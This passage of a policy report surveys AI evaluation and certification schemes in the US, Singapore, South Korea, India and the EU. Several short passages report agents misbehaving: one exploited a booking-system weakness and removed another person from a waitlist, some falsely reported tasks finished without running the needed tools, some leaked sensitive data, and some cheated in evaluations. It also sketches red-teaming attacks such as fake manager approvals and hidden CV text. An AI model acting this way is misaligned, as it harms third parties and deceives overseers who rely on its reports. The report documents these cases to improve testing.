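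AI 800-4 describes current practices and difficulties in monitoring AI systems after release, based on workshops with practitioners and a review of published research. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the newest document, a draft numbered SP 2400-801, on 24 November. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. A benchmark tests whether a model answers correctly, but a novice may fail to use a correct answer, or might have found it in a textbook without the model. Evaluators can measure uplift by giving the same exercise to two groups, one using the model and one using ordinary web search, and comparing how many people succeed in each.

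Such studies are expensive, and small ones are often inconclusive. Suppose that 6 of 30 people succeed with web search and 12 of 30 succeed with the model. The success rate has doubled, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus 3 to plus 43 percentage points, so the model might have made no difference. A finding of "no significant uplift" from a study of this size would be equally weak, but a developer could be tempted to present it as evidence of safety.

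Any score also means less if the model has trained on the questions. In July 2026 NIST started the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in select areas on data not available outside the programme, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

CAISSI has taken the same approach with a private partner. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the centre. The questions are dual-use, meaning that the same procedure could make a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. Models that identified a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often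 when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern.

Scale AI keeps the questions private. This becomes harder as the questions are used, because sending one to a model on its developer's servers also reveals it to the developer. The centre's agreement with the non-profit OpenMined and its work on agents that cheat in evaluations are part of the same effort to make test results more trustworthy.

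CAISI will also support evaluations of AI when federal agencies buy it, under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. This brings the centre closer to decisions about which results are good enough. A vendor could lose a sale over a poor result, although the evaluation would still be a second-party assessment.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

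Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Its third section gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to work with NIST and several other offices to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. A model that reaches a threshold set in this process becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The NSA is the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

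For a developer that takes part, the scheme works roughly as follows:

1. While the model is still in development, the developer asks the government whether it counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access to it, under rules that protect the developer's secrets.
3. The access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
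4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in important systems.

The 30 days run up to the date the developer releases its model to selected recipients, not to the public. A developer that wants to send its model to selected banks and utilities on 31 March could give the government access on 1 March. The order lets the developer decide when to release the model to the public.

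Nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can decline to take part and still release its model. A White House official said that the government had completed the framework by its deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

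The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers may decline to take part in voluntary evaluations, and that the criteria might be too narrow or the review too short to find the risks. The administration has not relied on voluntary measures alone. According to the same briefing, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers will presumably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer.

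### A label for powerful models

The designation is a little like a certificate, in that a named official applies a standard to a named model and reaches a decision. But the test measures only how well the model can hack, and a higher score makes the designation more likely. An accurate designation means that the model could do serious damage in the wrong hands.

Suppose two models are equally good at breaking into computers. One has safeguards that held up against weeks of expert attack, while the other's safeguards, like those of GLM-5.3, fail against simple techniques. Both are covered frontier models if the test measures only capability. The designation would also not depend on whether the developer guarded the model's weights closely or left them open to theft.

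A model that falls below the threshold has not passed a safety test either. It might be poor at hacking and still help someone grow a pathogen or give dangerous medical advice. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the NSA had examined its model and not designated it, but a buyer would be wrong to take that as approval. The designation is a sensible way for a government to identify models that deserve a closer look. It could also help certifiers decide where to start, since a more dangerous capability calls for stronger evidence about safeguards.

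### Secret criteria and a single judge

Nobody outside the scheme can check how the government decides which models count as covered frontier models, because the order contains no public definition of the term and the benchmark is classified. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September 2026. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then wrote to the group, declining to produce key documents.

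In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Without outside validation, nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. Certification normally gives these roles to separate bodies.

The order is less clear than the objection suggests. Three departments build the benchmark together. The sentence that gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director immediately follows a clause about the threshold, so on a strict reading it lets the director set the threshold. On individual models, the order states only that developers may approach "the Federal Government". Liu's reading, that the director both sets the threshold and judges individual models, is a natural one, and published rules would settle the matter.

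Some of the secrecy is justified. A serious hacking test may contain unpatched weaknesses in real software, and publishing it would help attackers exploit them. Developers could train models on published tasks, or tune them to score just below a known threshold. Foreign intelligence services could learn which capabilities worry the United States most.

These reasons for secrecy apply to the tasks and perhaps to the threshold, but they are much weaker for the rules of the process. An examination board keeps its questions secret until the exam, but it publishes the syllabus, the marking rules and the appeals procedure. The government could similarly publish the kinds of skill it tests, the number of models it has examined, and what a developer can do if it disagrees with the result, without revealing any tasks. Some of the documents it withheld may well contain sensitive details, but it could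 remove those details and release the rest.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as outside assessors while the tests stay secret. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order does not explain how a hospital or a bank would qualify for early access.

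The research centres would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government. They work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and an assessor that depends on a customer for contracts may be slow to tell that customer it is wrong. Even so, a second group of experts with access to the evidence would probably catch technical errors that a single agency would miss.

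How much this matters depends on the consequences of the designation. At present, a wrong decision delays a participating developer by up to 30 days or lets a dangerous model go to partners without early government review. If Congress made the tests compulsory, an error could keep a product off the market, and the developer would have a much stronger claim to see the standard.

### Three proposals in Congress

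The order's clause against licensing limits only what agencies can do under that section. Congress can still pass a law that requires licensing. By 4 December 2026 its members had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, the parent of NIST, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

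The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could stop a dangerous model, but developers would have no federal standard to build to beforehand, and a certifier would have none to certify against. Much would depend on how the regulator explained its first few decisions.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would come closest to a licence, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator would have to decide when the evidence is good enough, which AISI and CAISI have so far avoided doing. It would also need a rule for updates. If every new version required approval, a developer that changed its model every two months would file six applications a year, but if small changes were exempt, someone would have to define what counts as small.

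The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably see models during training and learn of changes as developers made them, which would help provide the evidence that outside assessors most often lack. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Developers would be less likely to escape responsibility by pointing to an approval if they still had to pay for the damage. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start. A developer releasing models at Z.ai's summer pace could put out about nine new versions in that time.

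## Singapore and South Korea: test kits, approved testers and voluntary certificates

Singapore gives companies free software for testing their own AI systems, and since October 2026 it has accredited private firms that test other companies' systems. South Korean law encourages developers to seek voluntary certificates, while a small state institute tests models. Neither country has a general requirement that AI products be certified.

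### AI Verify: testing a company's own claims

AI Verify is a testing framework with a software toolkit. Singapore's communications regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched it as a pilot in May 2022 and made it open source in June 2023, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA.

The technical tests check the fairness, explainability and robustness of conventional machine-learning models, such as those that sort loan applications or flag suspicious payments. For example, a bank could load its loan-approval model into the toolkit as a file. The toolkit treats the model as a black box, sending in test cases and recording the decisions. A fairness test might find that among past borrowers who repaid, the model would have approved 90% of the men and 81% of the women. An explainability test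 estimates how much each input, such as income or postcode, contributed to the decisions. A robustness test changes the inputs slightly and measures how much worse the model performs.

The other half consists of process checks. The bank's staff answer questions about how they built and supervise the model, and they record the evidence for their answers.

The toolkit then combines both halves in a report. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* covers 11 ethical principles in five areas and assesses each with technical tests, process checks or both. The fairness figures come from running the model, but no calculation can show whether the bank gives applicants appropriate information about the model, so for transparency the reader depends largely on the bank's own account.

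Only an unmodified report from the toolkit may be called an AI Verify Report, so a company cannot delete a page of unfavourable results and keep the name. It could still choose test data that favours its system. The company may also run the whole assessment itself, in which case the report is a first-party assessment, even if the software is official.

AI Verify has no pass mark. According to *Singapore touts need for AI transparency in launch of test toolkit*, a news report on the launch, IMDA intended the toolkit to validate developers' claims, not to define ethical standards. If the bank claims that its approval rates for men and women who repay differ by less than ten percentage points, the gap of nine points supports the claim. The bank, its customers or a court would decide whether nine points is acceptable. IMDA also stressed that the toolkit does not guarantee that a system is free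 from bias or security risks.

### Project Moonshot: testing language model applications

The foundation's other tool, Project Moonshot, is for large language models and the applications that companies build on them. It does much the same job as Britain's Inspect, but its makers intend it for compliance teams as well as programmers. A company links Moonshot to a model through a connector, and can write a connector for its own application so that the test also covers the company's instructions, documents and filters.

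Moonshot combines benchmarks with red-teaming. Users can add their own benchmarks to the standard ones, and either a person or an automated attacker can do the red-teaming. The online shop with the refund chatbot could run a standard benchmark for harmful content, then its own 40 customer messages. The automated attacker could then try hundreds of versions of the claim that a manager has already approved the payment.

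The result is a data file with the scores. A company can turn this file into an AI Verify summary report for "internal compliance", according to *moonshot cicd*, the guide to a version that developers can run automatically whenever they change their software. "Internal compliance" is a fair description of the report's status. The AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot Primer* (2024) advertises local control over both testing and the sharing of reports. This protects customers' data but also lets the company show outsiders only the results it likes.

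### What changes when testers examine the whole application

IMDA and the foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to find out how testing works on applications in use. It paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 testing firms. IMDA's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025) announced the results that May.

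The participants found that they had to work out which risks mattered for each application and that hardly anyone had suitable test data ready. Checking the final answer was often not enough, so testers also checked earlier steps, such as which documents an application had retrieved before it replied. Testers used language models to mark the answers, but the models needed careful instructions and their marking had to be checked by people.

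In one of the pairings, the firm SoftServe tested a tool for summarising medical reports at Changi General Hospital. A model's score on medical exam questions is weak evidence of how well such a tool works. A summary can contain only true statements and still leave out the finding that determines when the patient should come back. To catch such an omission, a tester needs realistic reports and doctors who can say what each summary should include.

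The pilot continued as a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. By May 2026, testers in the two programmes had examined 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). The companies volunteered, so the results cannot show how often AI applications fail in general. They are better evidence about testing methods, and IMDA used them to write a starter kit, a guide to testing applications built on language models.

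In October 2026 IMDA added a second kit for agents. It advises testers to examine what an agent does throughout a task as well as the outcome. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an example from Australia in which an agent that was supposed to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist. A scorer that checked only whether the user had a place could have given the agent full marks.

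In the first half of 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea jointly tested agents for data leaks. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reports that agents that were good at their tasks did not necessarily handle sensitive data safely. While following ordinary instructions, with no attacker involved, they could look up, pass on or disclose information that they should have left alone. Some also reported that a job was finished when they had not run the tools it needed. A certificate for an agent therefore needs separate criteria for completing the task and for handling data safely, and evidence from the tool log as well as from the agent's replies.

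### Accreditation for the testers

Singapore decided to accredit the firms that test AI applications, though it could have used these methods to certify the applications themselves. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. According to EDB (2026), the country's economic development agency, the foundation reasoned that businesses struggle to find capable testers because nobody has clearly defined what a qualified AI testing firm is.

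The programme opened on 14 October with five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the terms. An applicant must sell the technical testing of generative AI applications as a service, so a company that only sells testing software does not qualify. Assessors check each testing service the firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit. They also look at the firm's track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation costs nothing and lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply again.

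Approving testers has practical advantages over approving systems. The approval can outlast a change of model, as in Britain's plan, which starts with the skills of individual assessors. The foundation also doesn't have to decide how many wrong answers or leaked addresses are acceptable, which would differ between a hospital and a gym. A small country can assess a few dozen firms much more easily than thousands of AI applications. CREST, a membership body for security testers, made a similar choice in August 2026, when it launched its own accreditation for firms that test AI (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*).

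If the refund chatbot's vendor tells the shop that an accredited firm has tested it, the shop can conclude that somebody has checked the firm's methods and that the firm is unlikely to go out of business soon. The shop still has to read the findings to learn how the chatbot did. The foundation states that accreditation is "not a guarantee or certification" that AI systems are completely safe, and that changes made after an assessment are not covered. If the vendor connected the chatbot to the shop's payment system after the test, the assessment doesn't cover that integration either.

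The accreditation may not cover the test in question. The foundation recognises firms for specific competencies, and IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said accredited firms cannot necessarily test every type of system, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). A firm with a good method for finding invented facts may have little experience with agents that move money. The shop should therefore ask which competencies the foundation assessed and who commissioned the work. The programme's published criteria do not require anyone to disclose results, so a vendor that pays for a test can withhold a bad result.

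The foundation also has a stake in the industry, since it wants testing to grow and offers accredited firms introductions to customers. The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists Resaro among its premier members, along with IMDA and companies such as Google and Microsoft, and Resaro was then among the first five firms to receive accreditation. That is no evidence of favouritism, since a specialist testing firm is an obvious candidate for both membership and accreditation. But an outsider would have more reason to trust the decision if a body without members in the industry had made it, or if the foundation published its assessments. The foundation charges no fee, which removes one motive for leniency.

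The testing criteria could also become stricter. The starter kit is guidance that firms can follow in different ways. Singapore has proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which builds on AI Verify, the starter kit and the sandbox. Its purpose, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, is to make test results reproducible and comparable. Such a standard would give certifiers something to certify against, and two accredited firms that tested the same chatbot should get similar results.

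### South Korea's voluntary certificates

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Article 30, on verification and certification, lets the science ministry support certification that private organisations carry out on their own initiative, for example by issuing guidelines, paying for research and training specialists. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, such as systems for medical care or loan decisions, must try to obtain verification or certification beforehand. Government bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority to verified or certified products.

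The law therefore creates demand for certificates without requiring any. A duty to make an effort is hard to enforce, because a company can meet it and still have no certificate. The preference in public purchasing probably has more effect, because a firm that sells software to hospitals or ministries may find a certificate worth the cost.

The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a Korean standards body that also runs testing laboratories, has offered a voluntary certificate of AI trustworthiness since late 2023. The certificate covers a particular product or service, so it is more informative for a buyer than the accreditation of a tester. Its criteria come from requirements that the TTA and the ministry developed for the whole life of a system, from planning and data collection to operation, and include managing risks and reducing bias. A buyer can infer that an outside assessor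 has looked at how the developer handled these matters. However, some bias may remain, and a check on risk management does not measure whether the model could help someone break into a network. The TTA also sets the standards, tests the products and certifies them, much like the American start-up AIUC, but unlike AIUC it does not sell insurance on the products it certifies.

### Six evaluators

The Korean AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 as part of a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its staff check whether models can help with hacking, provide dangerous biological information or be prompted to bypass their safeguards. Like its British and American counterparts, the institute does not certify the models.

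*AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the institute's evaluation office had seven staff, six of them technical evaluators. The figures below come from the office of Lee Jeong-heon, who sits with the governing Democratic Party, and from the British institute's published numbers.

 Lee wants a larger and more independent institute, so he has a reason to stress the gap.

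| Country | Staff | Planned staff | Budget, in Korean won |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | | 8.9 billion |
| United States | 34 | 80 | about 23.2 billion |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, about 200 in the long run | more than 80 billion |
| United Kingdom | about 200, more than 100 of them technical | | about 121.6 billion |

The staff numbers are not strictly comparable, because the South Korean figure covers only technical evaluators and the others may include managers and policy staff. The British budget is almost 14 times the South Korean one.

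The institute is also short of computing power. It has five servers with the graphics processors that AI models run on, two of them rented. Lee's office doubts that this is enough to test models with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A rough calculation supports this doubt. At two bytes per parameter, such a model takes up 2,000 gigabytes. If each server has eight processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, it holds 640 gigabytes, so the model would need four of the five servers just to store its parameters. Testers can compress a model to make it fit, but the compressed model differs slightly from the original. Closed models do not pose this problem because they run on the developer's machines.

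The institute nevertheless tested 42 Korean and foreign models in the 16 months to April 2026, according to a list it released in May. If it had six evaluators throughout, each model received a little over two person-months of work on average. The list gave the models' names and the subjects of the tests but no scores. The main exception to this lack of published results was Kanana, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao, which the institute had tested together with the TTA.

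In June the institute changed course and published detailed figures from the joint test with Singapore, though it called the models A, B and C. Its director said that it would publish as much as possible from future evaluations unless the company refused, and that it might withhold some models' names. This improves on a bare list, but developers whose models did badly have the most reason to refuse, so the published results may look better than the full set. The institute could reduce this problem by publishing the number of refusals, and by reporting on open-weight models without asking, as its American counterpart does.

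Korean industry observers suspected that the earlier secrecy was also meant to hide scores that would show how far domestic models lag behind foreign ones. The science ministry runs a project to develop Korean models and also oversees the institute's parent body. Lee proposes amending the AI Basic Act to give the institute legal independence, with control over its own budget and staff. That would make unwelcome results easier to publish, but a team of six would still have to do the testing.

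### India's audit guidelines

India has made the companies that use AI responsible for auditing it. On 4 November 2026 its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued guidelines under which organisations classify every AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk and audit it across nine domains, including data quality, bias and explainability. The risk tier determines how deep, frequent and independent the audit must be, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). Organisations must also report AI security incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days. The guidelines are worded as obligations and produce audit findings about an organisation's systems, whereas Singapore's programme for checking testers and South Korea's product certificate are both voluntary. The guidelines' force is uncertain because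 they give no legal basis, start date or penalty, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). The reporting and logging duties may have a firmer legal basis than the audits, since CERT-In's binding directions of 2022 already impose the same six-hour and 180-day requirements for cyber incidents in general.

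## The European Union: conformity assessment under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make companies show that certain AI systems meet safety requirements before selling them, whereas the testing schemes in Britain, the United States and Singapore are voluntary. Most companies will do the assessment themselves, and only a few kinds of AI system will need a certificate from an outside body.

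The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its requirements for "high-risk" systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments adopted in July, postponed most of them by 16 months to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the requirements apply from 2 August 2028. The law firm Osborne Clarke has published a marked-up copy of the Act with the current wording, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

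### A CV-screening tool, from classification to sale

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads job applications and scores each candidate from 0 to 100. Under the Act, the company is the provider and an employer that uses the tool is a deployer.

The provider first works out whether the tool is high-risk. An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk because of its intended use. Annex III of the Act lists such uses in eight areas, including software that filters job applications in the area of employment.

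A provider can claim an exception for a system on the list by arguing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. The exception never applies to profiling, which is automated processing that evaluates people's personal characteristics, such as their likely performance at work. The scoring tool profiles people, so it is high-risk. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments removed the summary of those reasons from the database entry, so outsiders will see which exception the provider relied on but not why it thinks the exception applies.

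The tool then has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

| Requirement | What the provider must do | What it could mean for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level | Plan for recruiters who reject everyone with a score below 60 unread |
| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias | Check that a tool trained on German engineers' CVs works for Portuguese nurses |
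| Documentation | Describe the design, data and tests, with signed and dated test reports | Record which version passed which test |
| Logs | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Make it possible to trace how a candidate got a score |
| Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Show recruiters the tool's limits and let them reverse a rejection |
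| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each | Stop hidden text in a CV from raising the candidate's score |

The provider also needs a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and changing its products. The remaining steps are as follows:

1. The provider carries out the conformity assessment. For a CV tool, it checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the documentation shows a compliant tool, and that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation.
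2. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking sole responsibility for the tool's compliance, and keeps the declaration for ten years.
3. It adds the CE marking, the same mark that appears on kettles and toys. Software can carry a digital version.
4. It registers the tool in the EU database, with a copy of the declaration and the instructions for use.
5. After the sale, it collects information on how the tool performs. If it has reason to think that the tool no longer complies, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

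If an outside body has taken part in the assessment, its identification number appears next to the CE marking. A CV-screening tool's marking will have no number, because the provider assesses the tool itself. The instructions for use must state the tool's accuracy and are included in the database, so a rejected applicant or a journalist can look up the provider's claim. The provider keeps the test reports behind the claim and must show them to the authorities on request.

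Employers must also assign trained people to oversee the tool, and must suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. They must report serious incidents, which include deaths, injuries and breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. Systematic discrimination against older applicants could therefore count as a serious incident.

National authorities usually enforce these rules. If the same company makes both the tool and the general-purpose model it is built on, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the tool.

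### Which systems need a notified body

A notified body is an organisation, usually a private testing or certification company, that an EU member state has designated to assess products against EU law. Many high-risk AI systems do not need a notified body's assessment under the Act.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Maximum validity of a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition | A notified body, or the provider if it fully applies the official standards | Four years |
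| Systems in the other seven areas of Annex III: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections | The provider | No certificate |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires | Five years |

For biometric systems used by police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

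A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of each AI system. It can inspect the training and test data and demand further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have failed. The resulting certificate is called a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which is accurate because the procedure relies mainly on documents. The notified body must then audit the provider periodically, and it may retest the system during those audits. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements.

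The provider normally chooses its notified body, which gives the body a commercial reason to be lenient. Several rules counter this. A provider may not apply to two bodies at once, and a body that refuses a certificate must tell the others. Notified bodies may not sell consultancy that could compromise their independence. For systems under the AI Office, the Commission assigns the assessment to a notified body, so the body has less need to please the provider, although the provider still pays. Notified bodies' record with breast implants suggests that such precautions matter.

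*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) repeats the legal scholar Ebers's criticism that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. Self-assessment is common in European product law and is much cheaper than an outside assessment. A CV-screening tool meets some of the usual conditions for relying on it, since the provider can disable the tool remotely and risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for smaller firms). But penalties deter only if somebody notices the failure, and a faulty CV-screening tool is harder to notice than a faulty kettle because a wrongly rejected candidate may never learn that software played a part.

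The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other seven areas without a new Act. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies.

### Harmonised standards

The Act's requirements are broad, so providers need something more specific to build to. Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, are meant to provide this. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it does not. If a standard covers data quality but not human oversight, the provider still has to show by other means that its oversight is adequate.

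A provider may choose not to follow the standards and prove compliance in its own way. The provider of a CV-screening tool assesses its own system whether or not it follows them. The provider of a biometric system can do so only if it has applied the standards in full, so until the standards exist, every biometric system needs an outside assessment by a notified body. Once they exist, some providers will assess their own biometric systems instead.

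In July 2026 the standards committee still needed time to publish the standards, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). prEN 18286, a draft on quality management that went out for public comment in October 2025, was probably the furthest advanced. The European Union cited the delay in the standards as one of the main reasons for postponing the requirements. If the standards remain late, or do not adequately address fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which have the same legal effect.

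The notified bodies are also behind schedule, which the amendments attribute to delays in setting up national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. In the meantime, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the requirements for AI in products begin. Each designation uses codes to specify the types of AI that the body may assess, such as emotion recognition or generative AI. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies, so a buyer can check whether the number beside a CE marking belongs to a body qualified for that type of AI.

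Systems already on sale when the requirements start are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the CV tool's provider sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without an assessment. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems that public authorities use. It gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline. It may also discourage some from improving an old product, since a significant design change would bring the whole system under the Act.

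### When an update needs a new assessment

A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines it as a change after the sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

The provider of the CV tool might plan to retrain it every month on recent applications. In the original documentation, the provider could commit to releasing a new version only if that version finds at least 90% of the suitable candidates in a fixed test set, with a gap between men and women of no more than three percentage points. A June version that finds 91%, with a gap of two points, falls within the plan and needs no new assessment. Selling the tool for deciding which employees to promote would change its intended purpose, so the provider would have to assess it again.

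Replacing the language model inside the tool is a harder case. If the plan did not mention a replacement, the provider must determine whether the change affects compliance, and it can hardly do so without repeating many of the original tests. If the system has a certificate, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether to carry out a new assessment or issue a supplement to the certificate. A provider that assesses its own system decides alone whether a new assessment is needed, although the authorities can challenge that decision later.

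The exemption for planned changes suits software that changes often, but its strictness depends on the plan. A commitment to release only versions that pass stated tests limits what can change, while a plan that mentions only "model improvements" could exempt almost any update. Notified bodies can reject vague plans, but they do not assess CV-screening tools.

Customers can also become responsible for an assessment. An employer that substantially modifies the CV tool, or sells it under its own name, takes on the provider's duties. So does an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The chatbot's developer must then supply technical information and access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. If the developer has ruled them out, the employer would have to show without the developer's help that the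 system complies, which could be very difficult.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

General-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots, get no CE marking or certificate under the Act. The requirements for high-risk systems depend on the system's intended purpose. The data must represent the people on whom the system will be used, and the accuracy must suit the task. A general-purpose model has no single purpose for an assessor to test. A company that builds a CV tool on such a model must assess the tool, and the model's developer must give that company information about the model's capabilities and limitations.

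The Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the Commission publishes a list of such models. Being on the list, like having the American label for models that are good at hacking, does not mean that a model is safe. The developer must test the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, so the postponement does not affect them.

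Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined. The Code's chapter on safety and security commits developers of models with systemic risk to use independent evaluators as well as their own testers. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models, and adequate security for confidential information.

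A developer can do without outside evaluators in two cases: if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or if it searches early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and finds none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code also covers testing after release. Developers agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models, to the models' written reasoning where it exists, and to versions with the fewest safeguards, like those AISI tests in Britain. Developers also promise not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and not to retaliate against evaluators who followed certain rules for publishing their findings.

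An outside evaluation under the Code produces the kind of evidence a certifier would need, but nobody issues a certificate. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, chooses the evaluators for pre-release tests, and includes their findings in a report to the AI Office. The public may see only a summary. The European Union describes the legal effect of such codes as limited. Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, and the AI Office can still conclude that a developer who followed it has broken the law.

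### How accurate is "appropriate"?

Levy and Perl object that the Act requires risk to be acceptable but sets no numerical limit and provides no technical method for checking it. They contrast this with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. For the CV tool, the Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". One provider could consider 85% appropriate while a competitor aims for 95%, and both could sign the same declaration.

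The Act requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The provider chooses the metrics and thresholds until a standard or common specification narrows the choice.

The usual reply is that no single number could work for every high-risk system, so the number has to come from standards and context. The CV tool supports this reply. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable for a job. A tool that rejected everyone would be 90% accurate, because it would be right about the 900 unsuitable applicants. A tool that found 80 of the suitable applicants and wrongly let through 80 of the others would also be 90% accurate, but much more useful. Both tools would meet a legal minimum of 90%. If the suitable applicants included equal numbers of men and women, the 20 that the second tool missed could be four men and 16 women,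 and the accuracy figure would not show that either.

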